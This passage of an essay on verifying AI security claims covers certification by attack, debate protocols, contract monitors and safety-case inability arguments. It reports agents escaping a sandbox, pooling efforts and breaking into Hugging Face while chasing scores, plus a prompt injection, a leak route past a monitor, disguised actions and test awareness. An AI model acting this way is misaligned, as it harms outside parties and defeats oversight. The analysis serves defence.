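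He therefore proposes to make attacks a regular part of verification. After proving a system secure, its developers attack the real system or pay others to do so. When an attack succeeds, they first change the model until it also shows the flaw. They then repair the system, prove it secure again, and repeat the process.

If developers patch the system before changing the model, a new proof may succeed even though the model still can't represent the attack, and they won't notice when a similar flaw appears. Böhme also asks that the change cover the most general form of the attack. TLS 1.1 fell short of this because its designers reduced the particular time difference that attackers had used but left a smaller one of the same kind.

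The procedure depends on somebody reporting the attacks. Böhme treats a reward for reporting flaws as a kind of economic guarantee. If a company offers a large sum and nobody claims it, finding a flaw probably costs more than that. But people who find flaws can sell them elsewhere. Brokers have paid $2.5 to $3 million for a complete method of taking over a phone, and one has offered $20 million. An unclaimed reward well below those prices is weak evidence that no attack exists.

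## When the system being vouched for may itself be the adversary

In July 2026, AI systems undergoing a test attacked and got past a defence that had itself been tested. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents, meaning that a model chose an action, a program carried it out, and the model used the result to choose its next action. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer that was supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began to get out on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The research organisation METR sent investigators afterwards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning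 and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack, but many had received impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents.

OpenAI's report lists the risks that the sandbox's network controls were meant to address: uncontrolled outgoing traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little record of what a model did on the network. OpenAI set the controls according to its "understanding of the threat at the time". The list describes events to prevent but doesn't state what the attacker can do. The design, however, implies an attacker that works alone and cannot find a new flaw in the package service inside OpenAI's network,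 since agents could install software through that service and many of them shared one login for it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI had tested the sandbox, so its confidence came from certification by attack.

Some agents had already exceeded this implied attacker's abilities. By 26 May they had reached the internet through the package service, and from 26 June they had administrator access to that service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day. Böhme warns against this order, in which developers repair a system before revising their model of the attacker. OpenAI has since advised organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated operation needs continuous human direction or is limited by individual people's attention and coordination.

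### A security claim about the system itself

The general form of a security claim needs few changes to cover this situation. In the earlier formula $H$ stood for the list of assumptions. Here it stands for a harm, and $B$ is the trusted base, the components that must work correctly whatever the system does. Let $K_C$ be the set of all behaviours open to a system whose abilities are at most $C$. The claim is

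$$\text{for every } A \in K_C:\quad \Pr[A \text{ causes } H \text{ through } I \text{ within time } T] \le e, \quad\text{provided that } B \text{ works correctly,}$$

where $I$ is the interface. $H$ is an event, and the claim doesn't depend on whether the system is trying to bring it about. This is convenient, because motives are hard to establish. OpenAI describes the July agents as looking for solutions to their tasks online, whereas METR's investigators think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The harm to Hugging Face was the same either way.

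The limit $C$ is harder to state than its counterpart in cryptography. An adversary that can perform $2^{80}$ computing steps can do everything that one with $2^{60}$ can, so a single number is enough to state the limit. AI systems cannot be ranked this way, because one may find software flaws faster than most professionals but fail at simple planning, while another plans well but is poor at finding flaws. A usable $C$ therefore has to list particular things the system cannot do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a named program within a week.

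The list also has to cover every copy of the system that can cooperate. METR's investigators found that agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. Testing one agent would have underestimated $C$.

A cryptographer considers every adversary in a class because the real one is unknown and may not exist yet. An AI developer has the adversary on its own computers, as a specific set of trained weights. But nobody can predict from the weights how the system will behave in every situation, so the developer can't check all of its behaviour directly and still needs a class. It has to show that the system belongs to $K_C$ and then prove something about every system in $K_C$.

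The alternative is to estimate how often the system misbehaves. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during these tasks. The measured rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions of the public product. This estimate is useful, but it is an average over test runs and doesn't bound the worst behaviour. Even a low rate can make a break-in likely over many runs. METR's report mentions tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If one run in 10,000 led to a break-in, 30,000 independent runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The July runs weren't independent, since any agent could use what another had posted.

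The message board also extended $T$, because one agent's work stayed available after its run ended. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing keys and forgery code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. A one-hour limit on each run does little to bound $T$ if notes survive from one run to the next.

The interface $I$ consists of everything the system can affect, including things the designer didn't think of. The package service was meant to let agents install software. According to METR, its makers had not specifically designed it to stop different users from communicating, and one agent's requests were visible to others. The SSH proof failed in a similar way, because a real server revealed more than the single error symbol in the model.

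$B$ needs more care than in cryptography because the adversary may be able to attack it. $B$ includes anything people rely on to judge the system, such as logs and automatic scorers. METR's investigators examined about 1,300 records of single agents' actions. In roughly 7% of those they evaluated, the agent had successfully disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale.

### Claims that hold whatever the system can do

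Some claims need no limit $C$ at all, because a cheap check catches wrong answers from any source. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a good example in the 1970s. Suppose a system receives two $n \times n$ tables of numbers, the matrices $M$ and $N$, and returns a table $P$ that it claims is their product. Multiplying them again by the ordinary method takes $n^3$ multiplications. Freivalds's check picks a column $r$ of $n$ random zeros and ones and compares

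$$M(Nr) \quad\text{with}\quad Pr.$$

This takes three multiplications of a table by a column, or about $3n^2$ steps. If $P$ is right, the two results always agree. For example, the product of

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{is}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the system returns 51 instead of 50. With $r = (0, 1)$, $Nr$ is $(6, 8)$ and $M(Nr)$ is $(22, 50)$, but $Pr$ is $(22, 51)$, so the check catches the error. With $r = (1, 0)$, both sides are $(19, 43)$, so the check misses the error.

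No wrong answer passes more than half the time. Let $D = MN - P$, which has a non-zero entry $d$ in some row $i$ and column $j$. The wrong answer passes only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero. Fix all the random choices except $r_j$. Entry $i$ of $Dr$ is then a fixed number plus $d\,r_j$, and since $d$ is not zero, at most one of the two values of $r_j$ can make it zero. The wrong answer therefore passes one round with probability at most $\tfrac12$, and $k$ independent rounds with probability at most $2^{-k}$. For $n = 10{,}000$, forty rounds take about 1% of the work of multiplying again and miss an error with probability below one in a trillion.

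This property, that a checker accepts a false statement only with small probability, is called soundness. As with the one-time pad, the argument holds however much computing power the adversary has. The guarantee depends on a small trusted base, consisting of the arithmetic and the source of random numbers, and on the system committing to $P$ before anyone chooses $r$. A system that knew $r$ would be $(1, 0)$ could return 51 every time.

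Machine-checked proofs are the most important current example. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks a proof the same way whether a student or an AI system wrote it, and however they wrote it. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten model-generated results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. The results ran to 249 pages and each had a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written after being given roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that many, but not all, of the proofs came with Lean versions.

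For a manuscript with a complete Lean proof, a reader can ignore the model's reliability. For the rest, readers have to look for mistakes, which is certification by attack again. A company representative said that about half the results had gone out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

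Errors in statements and hypotheses can survive a complete machine check. The kernel confirms that the formal statement follows from the rules, but not that it matches the result in the paper's title. If a file mistakenly defines a kind of object with no members, anyone can prove that every object of that kind has any property they choose. An author can also add an unproved axiom. Lean will list the axioms a proof depends on, but someone has to read the list. If an untrusted system writes the formal statement as well as the proof, a person has to read the statement closely, because it is part of the trusted base.

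Such claims also cover only a system's answers, not its conduct. Two matrices have only one product, so the correct answer fully determines what the system returns. But a theorem has many proofs, and a specification usually allows many programs, so a system can choose among them. A program that provably sorts a list correctly may also send the list to a stranger, unless the specification rules that out.

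### Claims that hold against limited computation

A checker can sometimes learn more by asking questions than by reading an answer. In an interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985, a powerful prover tries to convince a verifier with modest computing power. In one of their examples, which uses the numbers from Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, the prover claims that $y$ is not a square modulo $n$. The verifier picks a random $x$ with no factor in common with $n$, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send $x^2$ or $yx^2$, and asks the prover which one it sent. A prover who knows the factors of $n$ can always tell, just as the receiver does when decrypting. But if $y$ were a square, both kinds of number would be random squares and the prover could only guess. A prover making a false claim therefore answers $k$ rounds correctly with probability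 at most $2^{-k}$, even with unlimited computing power.

*Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988) works with protocols whose soundness depends on what the prover can compute, which cryptographers now call arguments to distinguish them from proofs. Suppose a system claims that it can colour a map with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ, but the map is too big to send the whole colouring. For each region, the system hashes the colour together with a random string and sends the short digest. The verifier then picks a border at random, and the system reveals the colours and strings for the two regions. The verifier checks that they match the digests and that the colours differ.

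If no valid colouring exists and the map has 100 borders, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. The verifier finds it with probability at least 1% each time, so a false claim survives 2,000 questions with a probability of about two in a billion. This calculation assumes that the digests fix the colours in advance. A system that can find hash collisions can prepare a digest that matches "red" with one string and "blue" with another. It can then reveal two different colours for whichever border the verifier picks, and so pass every test even though the map has no valid colouring.

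Computing steps are a reasonable measure of ability here, because the owner of the hardware can calculate how many steps a system could have performed and compare that with the roughly $2^{128}$ needed to find a collision in a good 256-bit hash function by brute force. The system also has to find its collisions before it answers, so breaking the hash function years later cannot change what the verifier accepted, although claims made after the break give no assurance.

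On Rogaway's reading, "good" describes only what people know, but when the prover is an AI system, the claim has to cover the system's ignorance too. A system that had privately found the attack on SIKE in 2021, a year before people did, could have cheated in any protocol that relied on SIDH. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted on 1 August that Anthropic had spent $100,000 having its model Claude Mythos Preview look for weaknesses in cryptography, and that the model had found some. This doesn't imply that any standard hash function is in danger, but it does mean that people's past failure to find attacks is becoming weaker evidence about what the prover knows.

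### Claims that need a missing ability

The July sandbox was secure only if no agent could find and use an unknown flaw in the package service. This condition doesn't rest on a hard mathematical problem, and limiting the agents' computing steps wouldn't help, since they needed skill more than brute force. An argument that a system is secure because the adversary lacks some ability is called an inability argument. It is often the only argument available, because most of the things people want AI systems to do, such as writing software or running a laboratory, have no quick check like Freivalds's. Inability arguments also go out of date sooner than other kinds, since the next AI system may have the ability that the last one lacked.

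### What debate assumes about the debaters

Another approach uses one AI system to check another. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so that a judge could decide questions too hard for a human to answer alone.

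They supported this with a theorem about computation. In a complicated board game, a judge cannot check the claim that White can force a win by examining every line of play. But if two perfect players play the game once, the judge only has to follow that one game and see who wins. In the same way, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE with the help of two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. Without debaters, the judge could check only written solutions to NP problems. They also tried the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, using a program as the judge and showing it only six pixels of each picture. The program named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two opposing debaters chose them.

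The theorem requires perfect play. If a game lasts 40 moves with ten choices at each, there are $10^{40}$ possible lines, and an honest debater who can't search them may lose to a liar. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed this requirement for problems that a computation of manageable length can solve. A simplified version shows why this is possible. One debater claims to know the result of a computation with a million steps, and the other disputes it:

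1. The first debater states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point.
2. The second chooses the half that it says contains a mistake.
3. They repeat this within the chosen half until only one step is left, which takes about 20 rounds.
4. The judge checks that step.

An honest debater only needs to run the computation once. It then knows the true state at every point and can always steer the debate towards the liar's mistake, or state correct values with no mistake to find. Even a liar with unlimited computing power cannot change the outcome of the last check. In the full version, some steps can be human judgements, and the judge only has to make a few of them.

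This works only if the honest side can carry out all the steps. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a very large number has no factor below a certain size, and splits the claim into two, one for each half of the range. At least one half must contain a factor. An honest opponent who has to say which half at each split would end up finding the factor, which may be infeasible. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the factor is either. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It takes little effort to make, yet an opponent cannot find the flaw even when it is obvious that there must be one.

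*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) addresses this problem by changing what the honest side must do. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each part without having to find the flaw. The prover can win only by showing that the estimates are wrong, which it can't do if it cannot find the factor. The honest side then needs about as much computing power as its opponent.

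The result depends on a condition called stability, which requires that small errors in judging the steps of an argument not add up to a large error in the conclusion. An argument with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, fails this condition. The whole argument is only 37% likely to be right, and a slight error in every estimate would reverse the verdict. The proof therefore covers only questions that people can break into stable arguments.

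These results replace the fixed limit $C$ with a relation between two systems. The 2023 result requires the honest side to be able to finish the computation, and the 2025 result requires it to be roughly a match for its opponent. If a developer uses two copies of one model, their abilities should be about equal, although one may have the harder position to argue. All three papers also assume that the debaters oppose each other. The July incident gives some reason to doubt this, since hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately pooled their efforts. This evidence is limited because those agents weren't competing and could all gain from a trick that fooled the scorer. In a debate one side's gain is the other's loss, but a developer still has to make sure that the training rewards produce that rivalry.

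### Guaranteed safe AI

All these methods check statements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees about what a system does to the world, built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model, or that its probability of failing to is at most a stated bound. In the claim above, the specification defines $H$, and the world model becomes part of the trusted base.

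The main objection is that nobody knows how to specify harm formally. For a controller that keeps a tank below a set temperature, engineers can write both the specification and a decent model of the physics. For a system that advises people, the harm depends on what they do with the advice, so the world model would have to predict human behaviour. If the model is wrong, the proof is still valid, but the probability it gives doesn't apply to the real world. The Wi-Fi handshake failed in much the same way, although its designers only had to model two devices exchanging four messages.

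Defenders can answer that a specification can forbid something broader and easier to define instead of capturing harm exactly. For example, a rule that a drone must stay inside a fenced field avoids the need to define every kind of accident outside it. However, broad rules also forbid useful actions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help build the models and proofs, and they think the main alternatives are inadequate for systems whose failure would be catastrophic.

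The July break-in doesn't fit the objection very well. Its central harm was easy to specify as any agent traffic reaching the internet other than controlled software downloads. OpenAI had a rule that roughly prohibited this, but the component that enforced it failed. The objection is stronger for systems that work in the open, among people, where no single boundary separates acceptable effects from harmful ones. A guarantee of this kind therefore looks realistic first for systems whose effects all pass through a narrow, controlled channel, and even then the controls have to withstand attack by the system itself.

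### Writing down where a guarantee stops

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives an example of a guarantee built around such a gate. A security firm sends an AI agent to look for flaws in a client's websites. The agent may contact only the client's own subdomains, may request pages but not submit data, may make at most 10,000 requests, and may report only to the operator. Even these few rules need interpretation, because a subdomain can lead to another company's server and a page can redirect the agent elsewhere.

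The firm writes the rules as a contract. A monitor program sits between the agent and the outside world and checks each action before it happens. It allows the action only if the target is within scope, the kind of action is permitted and not explicitly forbidden, enough budget remains, and any declared disclosure goes to an approved recipient. In one example, a hostile page contains hidden instructions to send all findings to the attacker. The agent obeys, but the monitor blocks the request because the destination is out of scope.

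The theorem states that the record of completed actions always satisfies the contract, whatever the agent attempts. The proof starts from an empty record, which satisfies the contract. The monitor adds an action only if the record will still satisfy the contract, and a refused action leaves the record unchanged. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, so the result holds even for an agent that deliberately deceives its operator. David and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. Their trusted base includes the monitor, the points where it intercepts actions, and the contract, but not the model.

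What makes their work a useful pattern is how they state the limits. They distinguish an attacker who sees everything the agent does, such as the owner of a hostile website, from one who can plant false content but sees only part. For each they sort what an operator might want into what they can prove, what they can only make less likely, and what they leave out:

| What the operator wants to prevent | Attacker sees everything | Attacker sees part |
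|---|---|---|
| Actions outside the permitted targets, methods and budget | Provable | Provable |
| Declared findings going to the wrong recipient | Limited | Provable |
| Harmful content inside a permitted request | Mitigation only | Mitigation only |
| Information hidden inside permitted content | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Information conveyed by the timing of requests | Out of scope | Out of scope |

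The monitor's record of a request includes the destination and the method but not the exact page. An agent could therefore leak a stolen password by putting it in the name of a page it requests from an allowed site, and the guarantee would not cover this. David and colleagues also list duties that the theorem leaves to whoever installs the system. The installer must ensure that every real action produces a correct entry for the monitor and that no action goes ahead after a refusal. For encrypted web traffic, this means intercepting requests before encryption, because a monitor deeper in the operating system could see a request's destination but not its method.

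The July incident shows what these duties involve. Suppose OpenAI had placed such a monitor between its agents and the package service, with a contract that permitted requests to the service. The agents reached the internet by making the service send requests for them. The monitor would have allowed their requests to the service, and the outside connection would have come from a machine it didn't cover. The theorem would still be true, but its assumption that every effect passes through the monitor would have been false.

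*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that compares an agent's stated reasons for an action with facts held on a server. The paper lists what lies "outside the guarantee envelope", including malicious code inside an authorised tool and side effects that bypass the gateway. For most software, an operator can reasonably assume that nobody will take over an authorised tool from the inside. When the agent using the tool can find new flaws in it, the operator is assuming that the agent is unable to take it over.

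## Arguing that an AI system is unable to cause a harm

An operator who assumes that an agent cannot take over its own tools needs a reason to believe it. AI developers have begun to set out such reasons in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from older industries, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six industries in the UK use it and proposes it for advanced AI. In that paper's version, a developer lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable and argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below a threshold, such as 0.1%.

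A safety case can mislead the people who write it. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, and its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", whose writers would look for ways the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend having both, with outside experts writing the risk case.

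Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for safety into four kinds, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), if he is in jail (control) or if he doesn't steal (trustworthiness). The owner may also rely on the word of the head of a security service (deference). An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the system is unrestricted, whereas a control argument depends on the restrictions. The contract monitor between an agent and the internet would support a control argument. Clymer and colleagues consider inability arguments practical and potentially strong, but doubt that such arguments will last, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

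Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and found that most safety cases for AI make conditional claims and support them with test results. Safety cases usually consist of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Lee and colleagues call inability arguments "intrinsic", but they put trained refusals in the same category. A system that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still know how, so its refusal doesn't show that it is unable to help.

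### The premises

Written out, the inability argument has four premises:

1. Causing the harm requires a certain ability, $C$.
2. If the system had $C$, the tests would reveal it.
3. The system scores below the threshold for $C$ by a margin.
4. The system in use has no tools, time or modifications that the tested system lacked.

If all four premises are true, the system cannot cause the harm. Premises 1 and 2 together mean that any system able to cause the harm would pass the tests. This step resembles the reduction for ElGamal, but that reduction contains a procedure for turning an attack into a solution. Nobody has a procedure for turning a successful attack on a power station into a good score on practice puzzles, so experts have to judge whether the two need the same skills.

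Premise 1 covers every route to the harm, including routes that nobody has thought of. Developers usually get their list of routes from a red team, people whose job is to think like attackers. Clymer and colleagues expect any red team to miss some. A developer can therefore argue only that its red team is about as good at finding routes as the people who might misuse the system, which requires estimating who those people are and what they can spend. The developer can also choose as $C$ an ability so basic that nearly every route needs it. A single incident caused by a system without $C$ would refute the premise, but for the worst harms that evidence would come too late to prevent serious damage.

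Premise 2 matters because nobody can safely test whether a system can build a biological weapon. Developers instead use proxy tasks, which are harmless but meant to require the same ability. Clymer and colleagues' example is a set of questions about developing such weapons, with a pass mark of 50%. A system with the ability may still fail because the prompts are poor or it is holding back. The usual response is to train the system on worked examples and test it again, since a system that still fails after seeing how to do a task probably can't do it. Clymer and colleagues admit that nobody understands the assumptions behind this response very well.

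Premise 3 is weaker than it sounds if it rests only on counting failures. Suppose a system fails all 100 attempts at a task. A system with a 3% chance of success per attempt would do the same about 5% of the time, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 3%. At 3%, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. To show with the same confidence that this attacker has at most a 1% chance of ever succeeding, the developer would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

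A better approach is to test easier versions of the task. If the harm would take a team of experts months and the system fails at tasks that take one expert an hour, a few of those failures are stronger evidence of inability than thousands of failures at the hardest task. Clymer and colleagues call this gap a margin of safety. It has the same purpose as the extra key length a designer adds when a security reduction is loose, except that nobody knows how to convert a gap in difficulty into a probability.

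Premise 4 can fail after testing. Users may connect the system to software the testers never tried, and better prompts and tools have often made language models much more capable without retraining. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can train the model further and the developer can no longer withdraw it. A developer who keeps the weights secret can watch for new methods, test again and withdraw the system if it becomes dangerous.

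Doubts about the premises add up. If a developer has a 5% doubt about each of four premises, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%. If a false premise would lead to a catastrophe in one case out of a hundred, the risk is at most 0.2%, which is twice the threshold that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. Published safety cases rarely estimate risk this way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument built on "red lines" for particular abilities, but doesn't claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for systems of the near future.

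### A template for cyberattacks

The most detailed public example is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, who worked with the UK's AI Safety Institute. Their top claim is that a system creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They state this in words because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical risk.

They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Nobody can test a system for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks their safety case relies on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the case and a way to take the system offline quickly, rather than on the system's inability to cause harm. They acknowledge that harm may come faster than anyone can react, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

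For conventional attacks, Goemans and colleagues describe the adversary about as precisely as the Common Criteria manual does. They list seven kinds of attacker, from a novice with no technical skills to a state that spends up to $1 billion and several years on one operation. Their worked example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who knows little or nothing about cybersecurity and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, such as a power or water supply. The AI system poses this risk if it can raise that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

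The proxy tasks are two sets of puzzles, one about finding flaws and one about exploiting them. The solver must retrieve a string of characters hidden in a computer system, so a program can mark the answers. To set the threshold, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do without the AI system. Suppose that, out of 40 puzzles, non-experts solve 4 on their own and apprentices solve 14. If non-experts with the AI system solve 8, the developer can claim that it doesn't raise them to apprentice level, with a margin of 6 puzzles. Better software around the AI system could double the system's contribution from 4 puzzles to 8 without breaking the claim. If the contribution tripled, non-experts would solve 16 and the claim would fail.

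Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", objections that could defeat each step. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose puzzles that the system does badly on. Volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as real criminals. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer's list of risks may be incomplete. For this last problem, they suggest working with national security authorities.

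The template is for a hypothetical system, so it has no scores. Its most doubtful step is the rule for choosing which attackers to consider. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a system that cannot enable those is unlikely to be dangerous in others. But a tool can be useless to a beginner and still save an expert weeks of work. They also left attacks by AI systems acting on their own to future research, because such attacks seemed speculative in 2024. But in July 2026, AI agents that weren't helping a human attacker broke into Hugging Face.

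The template's conclusion no longer holds for leading models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April 2026, because it feared that the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws by itself would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Developers need control arguments for models like this. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a document that reports a model's test results, describes classifiers in its general-access model Fable 5 that detect requests for cyber work.

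### Systems that would have to hide

Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, made an inability argument in which the adversary is the AI system, rather than a person with an AI tool as in the cyber template. They wanted to rule out harm from scheming, in which a system knowingly and secretly pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. They reasoned that successful scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Situational awareness is the ability to reason about oneself, one's environment and one's deployment in pursuit of a goal.

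"Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness" describes five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. According to the paper, a model that doesn't succeed on these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming in real use. None of the leading models tested showed a worrying level of either ability.

If scheming requires both abilities, a system that lacks either one cannot scheme, just as a forger needed both keys in the protocol with two shared keys. However, how much stealth a system needs depends on how closely people watch it, and it needs none if nobody reads the logs. An inability argument about scheming therefore includes a control argument, because it assumes a certain quality of oversight.

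Evidence from 2026 makes it hard to claim that the leading models still lack these abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic reported this model, released in February, could often tell tests from real use without saying so. METR also found some successful, small-scale concealment among the July agents. These observations don't show how the 2026 models would score on the sixteen tests.

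Anthropic now supports its claims about covert misbehaviour partly with arguments other than inability. In July, it judged the risk from Claude Opus 5 to be very low because the model showed no new worrying tendencies and its covert abilities didn't reduce confidence in the assessment. In September, in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

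### Ruling out a threshold

Many inability arguments in current system cards concern thresholds that the developer defined in advance. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of its policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In an outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR describes a model at CB-2 as one that would let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon.

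If a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, the cautious response is to act as if it has. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes an early example. The company could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it declared that Astra had reached that level. A failed inability argument doesn't show that a system has the ability, but it leaves the developer without that argument as a reason to rely on the system lacking it.

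Anthropic's recent models fall between its two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It placed Opus 5 between the two thresholds in July and concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. It treats the newer Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1.

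Whether a model has reached a threshold depends on how the threshold is worded as well as on the model's scores. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects to a change Anthropic made to its policy around May 2026. The CB-2 threshold had covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" with novel weapons. The new wording covers only models that can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts, and Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's explanation that this expertise is the real obstacle. If Anthropic is right, the change improves premise 1, because it names the ability the harm requires, but it also weakens the resulting claim. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds close to the old definition, although that help may not have concerned novel weapons.

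Developers can also argue by comparison with a more capable model. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automating AI research because it scored lower on every automated evaluation than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already placed below the threshold. This saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Mythos 5 carries over to Sonnet 5. The argument also can't be used for the most capable model, because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

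Existing tests may be too easy for the most capable models. According to *Section 2* of the same online summary, Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on many evaluations. Such scores leave no margin for premise 3, so the developer has to rely more on expert judgement. Since February 2026, Anthropic has put less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. MCNAIR points out that the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of was an RNA design task from May.

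Some definitions give a reader much more to check than others. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines the Critical cyber level as a model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

| Claim | Adversary | Time and resources | Ability that must be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
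| Cyber template | Technical non-expert | Up to $1,000 and several weeks | Raising this person to apprentice level |
| Not CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Left implicit | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons |
| Not CB-2 | Well-resourced team | "Well-resourced", without figures | Replacing rare expertise for novel weapons |
| Not Critical (cyber) | Left implicit | Left implicit | Attacking well-defended systems unaided |
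| Stealth and awareness tests | The AI system | Left implicit | Evading oversight, or understanding its own situation |

The cyber template sets no limits on time or money, which affects what would count as refuting its claim. Suppose a model helps somebody find an unknown flaw after six months and $500,000 of computing. This doesn't contradict the claim. Without those limits, critics and developers can disagree indefinitely about whether such a case matters, much as machine-learning researchers did about attacks on defences that had no stated adversary model.

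### Models in use inside the company

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, but their staff start using the model earlier. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it publicly. Internal versions may lack safety filters and may have access to the systems that train and test later models. A claim about the public version doesn't cover them, because premise 4 fails.

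Delaney and colleagues propose a standard report on such use. It considers two adversaries, the AI system and a malicious insider, and asks three questions about each:

- Does it have the means, including the ability to act without anyone noticing?
- Does it have a motive?
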